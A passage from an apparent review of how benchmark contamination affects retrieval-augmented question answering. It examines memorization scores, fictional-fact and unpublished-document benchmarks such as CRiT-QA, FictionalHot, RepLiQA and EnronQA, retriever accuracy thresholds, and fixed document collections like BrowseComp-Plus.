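Here $i$ runs over the possible outputs, $P_{\text{rag}}$ is each output's probability with the passages, and $P_{\text{para}}$ is its probability without them. If the passages don't change the probabilities, $Z$ is 0. The method flags an answer as memorized if $Z$ falls below a threshold, which the researchers set using 500 questions they considered clean.

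The next table applies the formula to the question about who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, treating every answer except "Jack Higgins" as one alternative.

| Situation | P("Jack Higgins") without passages | P("Jack Higgins") with passages | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer and a passage confirms it | 95% | 99% | 0.02 |
| The model doesn't know and a passage states it | 5% | 99% | 2.9 |
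| The model doesn't know and the passages are irrelevant | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The score separates the first two situations well, but it is also low when retrieval returns useless passages. Researchers would therefore need to check that the answer was correct before treating a low score as evidence of memorization. Even then, a low score wouldn't show that the model didn't use the passage, because a model that used it but could have answered correctly without it would also score low.

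Le and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 questions about wireless networks. They labelled half contaminated because the answers were in the dataset's fixed collection of facts, and half clean because the answers needed newly added measurements. They did not check whether the models had trained on those facts. The method separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best rival. At a threshold that caught 95% of the contaminated questions, it also flagged 36% of the clean ones. Le and colleagues say these errors fit their theoretical guarantee, but their target for false alarms was 5%.

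The theory also has a gap. It treats the output with retrieval as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{rag}} = (1-\eta)P_{\text{para}} + \eta Q$$

where $Q$ is what the model would produce from the passages alone and $\eta$ is their influence. Le and colleagues derive that $Z$ can't exceed $\eta^2/(2(1-\eta))$, or about 0.006 when $\eta$ is 0.1. Suppose instead that the model gives "Jack Higgins" a probability of 0.1% without the passages and the passages make it certain. At the same $\eta$, the mixture gives it about 10%, and $Z$ is 0.37. The bound therefore fails when the passages support an answer that the model had considered very unlikely.

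The method is described as black-box, but it needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. For models on those services, counting answers with and without retrieval is more practical.

### Changing facts about real subjects

If a benchmark's documents state invented facts, a model can't have learned the expected answers from ordinary text. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) provides such documents for the original MuSiQue questions. A language model replaced each step's answer with an invented one and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. It then wrote misleading paragraphs that form false trails to wrong answers of the right type, such as another person or place. A four-step question has four false trails, each departing from the correct reasoning at a different step.

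The researchers gave the models the text directly, so the test measures how the models use evidence, not how they find it. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Altered paragraphs | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| Altered and misleading paragraphs | 19.3% | 47.7% |
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scoring counts only the invented answer as correct, so a model that gives the true answer from memory is marked wrong. The models that scored zero may therefore still have had relevant knowledge. Gemini's score with misleading paragraphs is uncertain, because the main results list a different figure, 44.3%.

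Yun and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two rows to the difficulty of overriding stored facts. The models also lost the help that memory had given them on the original questions, and the rewritten text may have been harder to follow.

The gain formula gives a rough estimate of how much losing help from memory matters. Suppose the altered score measures how often a model can answer from the paragraphs alone, and the paragraphs never make it miss an answer it knows. Lost memory would then explain Gemini's whole drop if it knew about 17% of the original answers, which is plausible. Qwen2.5-7B would need to have known about 14%, but it scored only 3.1% on closed-book MuSiQue in Li and colleagues' tests. At that level, lost memory explains about 2 points of its 10-point drop. Most of the drop must therefore have another cause, such as conflict with what the model knew or a flaw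 in the rewriting.

Counting how often a model gave the true answer instead of the invented one would help separate these causes. A model that keeps giving the true answer is relying on memory rather than the text. If its errors are mostly unrelated names, the problem is more likely to be the text or the reasoning. Yun and colleagues don't report this count, though they warn that generated text may contain patterns that models could exploit.

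### How much difference the wording makes

*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used new questions as well as altered facts. The researchers had a language model replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change the wording. People checked the results. For each passage, a language model wrote three questions, which took two, three and four steps to answer. The researchers compared scores on these questions with scores on 900 unaltered ones, 300 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

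When given the passages, GPT-4 scored 69.9%, 59.7% and 57.3% on the three original datasets. On the altered passages, it scored 53.1% on two-step questions, 44.5% on three-step and 42.3% on four-step. Wu and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the original scores. That may be partly true, but the original and altered sets contain different questions, which could differ in difficulty.

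A smaller experiment is more informative. The researchers altered another 300 passages from HotpotQA and tested models after each stage, using only two-step questions.

| Exact match (%) | Original | Names and phrases replaced | Also reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.4 | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 57.9 |

Rewording accounted for 19% to 42% of the total drop across the six models tested. The facts had already been changed before the rewording, so loss of remembered answers can't easily explain this part of the drop. Translation may have made the passages less clear, or the models may have processed the original Wikipedia wording better because it was familiar.

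Wu and colleagues also asked about each step separately. GPT-3.5 answered 31% of the two-step questions correctly, but got at least one step wrong in more than half of those cases. GPT-4 got at least one step wrong in about 18% of the two-step questions it answered correctly. Because the passages had been altered, these answers more likely came from shortcuts, such as picking the only person named in a passage, than from memory of the real facts. Exact-match scoring may also have rejected some correct answers to the steps. Removing memorized answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model reached a correct final answer by following the evidence.

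### Inventing entities

Questions about invented entities avoid a direct conflict with what the model knows. Li and colleagues built FictionalHot from a 10% sample of the questions in the seven standard datasets. They used GPT-5 to replace the real entities with fictional ones (Taylor Swift became "Lila Starling") and to write encyclopedia-style documents with new answers. They added the documents to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a system has to find them among millions of real passages.

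The table compares systems built on Qwen2.5-7B. Like Search-R1, ZeroSearch and ReSeek are search agents trained with reinforcement learning. ReSeek is the researchers' own.

| Exact match (%) | TriviaQA | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 40.8 | 0.1 |
| One retrieval step | 58.5 | 1.2 |
| Search-R1 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| ZeroSearch | 65.2 | 3.1 |
| ReSeek | 64.0 | 6.1 |

The near-zero score without retrieval shows that memory could not supply the answers after the replacement. Li and colleagues think the contrast with TriviaQA probably reflects training-data overlap, but ordinary knowledge of the facts could also explain it.

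The low scores on FictionalHot with retrieval are harder to interpret. One retrieval step added 17.7 points on TriviaQA but 1.1 on FictionalHot. If the only change were that the model no longer knew the answers, retrieval should have added more on FictionalHot than on TriviaQA. Retrieval must have corrected at least 30% of the answers that the model missed from memory on TriviaQA, compared with about 1% on FictionalHot.

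Another experiment raises doubts about whether the agents used the fictional documents at all. Li and colleagues replaced the local collection with Google search, which could not find those documents. ReSeek's score barely changed, from 6.1% to 5.9% for the 7B version and from 5.9% to 5.5% for the 3B version. Li and colleagues say they expected this because Google has no information about the invented entities. But if the correct answers had come from the documents, the score should have fallen close to zero without them.

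ReSeek may have guessed some answers, such as common countries or years, and may have learned others in training. Li and colleagues write in the main text that they trained ReSeek on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but an appendix lists the training data as "hot_benchmark", which resembles the name of the full suite that includes FictionalHot. Two other versions, trained from base models with a different algorithm, scored 38.8% and 29.1%. Li and colleagues don't explain these two scores, which are far above all the others and could be errors.

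They also argue that FictionalHot isolates reasoning from stored knowledge because the 3B and 7B versions score almost the same. But both scores are close to zero, and scores that low would be similar whatever the test measured.

To interpret a low score on fictional material, researchers need to know how often the retriever found the right document and how accurately the model answers when given that document directly. High accuracy with the document suggests that the search caused the low score, while low accuracy suggests a problem with the text or the model reading it. SeedRG includes a test of this kind. Accuracy fell, but GPT-5 still answered 43% of the altered HotpotQA questions from the gold evidence, so fictional entities alone don't explain scores as low as 1%.

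### Writing questions about unseen documents

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had people write the fiction for RepLiQA, which avoids the errors that a language model can introduce when it rewrites real passages. They paid a contractor whose writers invented 17,954 articles of about 1,000 words each. Other workers wrote five questions for each article from a summary, and a third group answered them from the full text. About 20% of the questions had no answer in the article, so the dataset also tests whether a model labels such questions unanswerable.

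The researchers tested 18 models on RepLiQA and on TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia documents. They measured recall, the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Every model had higher recall on TriviaQA. Cohere's Command R+ had about half the recall on RepLiQA that it had on TriviaQA.

Some models were also tested on both datasets without documents. Their recall on TriviaQA did not fall much, and the GPT models did slightly better without the document, so the TriviaQA scores with documents are weak evidence of reading ability. Recall on RepLiQA was low, although recall can give some credit to a wrong answer that shares words with the right one. RepLiQA's articles and questions may also be harder, so the gap between the datasets isn't a pure measure of memory.

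Larger models consistently did better on TriviaQA when answering without documents, but not on RepLiQA when given documents, where GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o, for example. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that size improves recall from memory more reliably than it improves reading. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *EnronQA* from the energy company Enron's emails, which a US regulator released in 2003. They removed duplicates and unsuitable messages, leaving 103,638 emails from 150 inboxes, and used language models to write 528,304 questions about them. They kept a question only if Llama 3.1 70B and a Mixtral model agreed on the answer when they saw the email and failed without it.

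Llama 3.1 70B scored below 5% on EnronQA without documents, which Ryan and colleagues take as evidence that models have not memorized the emails. But they had already removed the questions that the same model could answer without them, so its low score was almost guaranteed. A model not used to filter the questions would be a better test, especially since the emails have been public for over 20 years.

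### How accurate a retriever has to be

Ryan and colleagues also measured how good a retriever must be before it improves on memory. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the right document for a chosen share of the questions and a random document for the rest. On Natural Questions, retrieval beat the closed-book score only if the model received the right document more than about 50% of the time. On TriviaQA, the threshold was about 85%. On EnronQA, any level of retrieval helped.

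The threshold follows from three accuracies. Let $k$ be the model's accuracy without a document, $g$ its accuracy with the right one, and $b$ its accuracy with a wrong one. If the retriever finds the right document for a share $\rho$ of the questions, retrieval helps when

$$\rho g + (1-\rho)b > k, \quad\text{or}\quad \rho > \frac{k-b}{g-b}$$

If $k$ is 70%, $g$ is 80% and $b$ is 20%, the threshold is 83%. If the model mostly ignored wrong documents, so that $b$ was 60%, the threshold would be 50%. The threshold therefore depends on how the model handles wrong documents as well as on what it learned in pretraining.

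Ryan and colleagues tuned the prompt using only correct documents, which may have made the model trust wrong ones too much. A prompt that allowed for retrieval errors could have lower thresholds. But the wrong documents a real retriever returns are often on the right topic, and may mislead a model more than random documents do.

Accuracy rose steadily with better retrieval on all three datasets, so a better retriever would have produced higher scores than a worse one even when both did worse than memory. The suggestion that accuracy changes on TriviaQA below the 85% threshold may reflect memory more than retrieval quality is therefore too strong.

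Accuracy on EnronQA doesn't always reflect retriever quality, even though the closed-book score is low. BM25 put the right email among the top five results for 87.5% of questions, while ColBERTv2, a vector-based retriever, did so for 54.1%. Yet Llama 3.1 70B answered 77.1% of questions correctly with BM25 and 74.6% with ColBERTv2. The model must therefore have answered at least 20% of all questions correctly when ColBERTv2 had missed the target email. Its closed-book score was too low to explain most of those answers. Other emails may have contained the same information, or the language model that graded the answers may have been lenient.

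### Why publication starts the exposure again

A benchmark question may no longer be unseen once someone publishes it or sends it to a company that might train on it. Monteiro and colleagues treat RepLiQA's first part as potentially leaked from late May 2024, about two weeks before its release, because they had sent it to outside services to test models. They released the other four parts between December 2024 and June 2025. Training data collected since then may include all five.

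The staggered release allowed a check for leakage while it lasted. Monteiro and colleagues assigned the articles to the five parts at random within each topic, so the parts should be equally difficult. If a model did better on the older parts than on the newest, leakage would be a likely cause, so the researchers recommend reporting each part separately. With almost 18,000 questions in each part, a difference of about 1 point in recall would be detectable.

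Ryan and colleagues' memorization experiment shows that a model can learn the answers to a public test if developers train on it. They trained add-on weights for Llama 3.1 8B on reworded EnronQA questions and their answers, then asked the original questions. After ten passes over 20,000 facts, the best version answered 75% correctly. Fine-tuning on questions is much heavier exposure than a single appearance in pretraining, but the result shows that basing questions on private documents does not permanently protect a test from memorization. Invented facts are no safer, because a model can learn that the fictional Lila Starling released an album in 2007 as easily as it learns a true date.

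Researchers can respond to contamination by making new editions of a benchmark. Yun and colleagues can rerun their software to produce different invented facts, and Dammu and colleagues can rebuild iAgentBench for any period. For each edition of iAgentBench, software picks topics getting attention in the news, collects web pages about them, and maps the links between their themes. A language model then writes questions that combine at least two themes, and three other models check the questions.

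Recent topics don't guarantee that the answers are new. The four models answered 36% to 58% of the iAgentBench questions without search. Some news topics run for years, and a detailed question can make its answer easy to guess. On LiveBrowseComp, by contrast, closed-book scores were below 2%. Checking a benchmark's freshness therefore requires a closed-book test as well as a date.

New editions also make progress harder to measure. If a model scores 60% on one edition and its successor scores 65% on the next, the questions may have become easier. Researchers can avoid this problem by running both models on the latest edition, though this requires extra runs and isn't possible for models that are no longer available.

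### Fixing the collection

BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with 100,195 web documents that every system searches. Chen and colleagues dropped questions if o3 found no usable supporting evidence or cited a page they couldn't download. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and kept those where they could verify every clue.

Each remaining question has on average about 6 documents with evidence, 3 of which contain the answer, and 76 distracting documents. The test may be easier than the original BrowseComp because it omits about a third of the questions, often those whose evidence was hard to collect.

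The benchmark is useful for comparing retrievers. Chen and colleagues tested the same agents with both BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a vector-based retriever. The last column gives the average number of searches per question with BM25.

| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Difference (points) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 | 10.0 |
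| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 23.2 |

On the live web, differences like these could come from changes in the search service or its index. Here the documents stayed the same, so the retriever mattered.

The smaller differences for o3 and GPT-5 have at least two possible explanations. These agents searched more than twice as often as the others, which may have made up for a weaker retriever, and they may also have known more of the answers. The evidence labels help a little in separating these explanations. With BM25, GPT-5 found 62% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 found 16%, so much of GPT-5's lead came with better evidence. But an agent that already suspects the answer can write better queries, so a high retrieval score can also reflect stored knowledge.

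Researchers can also use the collection to compare different ways of searching. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares agents that use a search index with agents that explore the same files through command-line tools. This comparison would be hard to run on the live web, where an agent can't download every page.

The collection still affects how hard the search is. The Wikipedia version of BrowseComp described in *CORE* has 6.1 million articles and 388 labelled links between questions and relevant pages, fewer than two per question. Finding one of those pages may be harder than finding one of six in a collection of 100,000. Neither collection would lower the score of a model that had memorized the answers, so researchers also need closed-book results.

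### Choosing a remedy for each comparison

The best remedy depends on which systems a researcher wants to compare.

| Remedy | One model with and without retrieval | Two retrievers with the same model | Two models with the same retriever | Small model with retrieval and large model without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring existing questions | Shows how many answers retrieval corrects and spoils | Separates finding new answers from spoiling known ones | Fair on questions that neither model knows, but these are harder than average | Shows what each model knows, but not whether the questions leaked |
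| Fictional or altered facts | Removes remembered answers, but odd text or conflict may lower the score | Useful if the invented documents are as easy to find as real ones | Removes the advantage of knowing more, but conflict may affect the models differently | Unsuitable, because the large model can't know the answers |
| Unpublished or new documents | Works until the material leaks, if closed-book scores are low | Works until then, if other documents don't repeat the answers | Works until then, if neither model helped select the questions | Unsuitable for comparing general knowledge, because the large model has had no chance to learn the answers |
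| Fixed collections | Makes the search repeatable, but leaves remembered answers in both scores | The best use, because both retrievers search the same documents | Gives both models the same evidence to find, but not the same prior knowledge | Controls only the small model's search |
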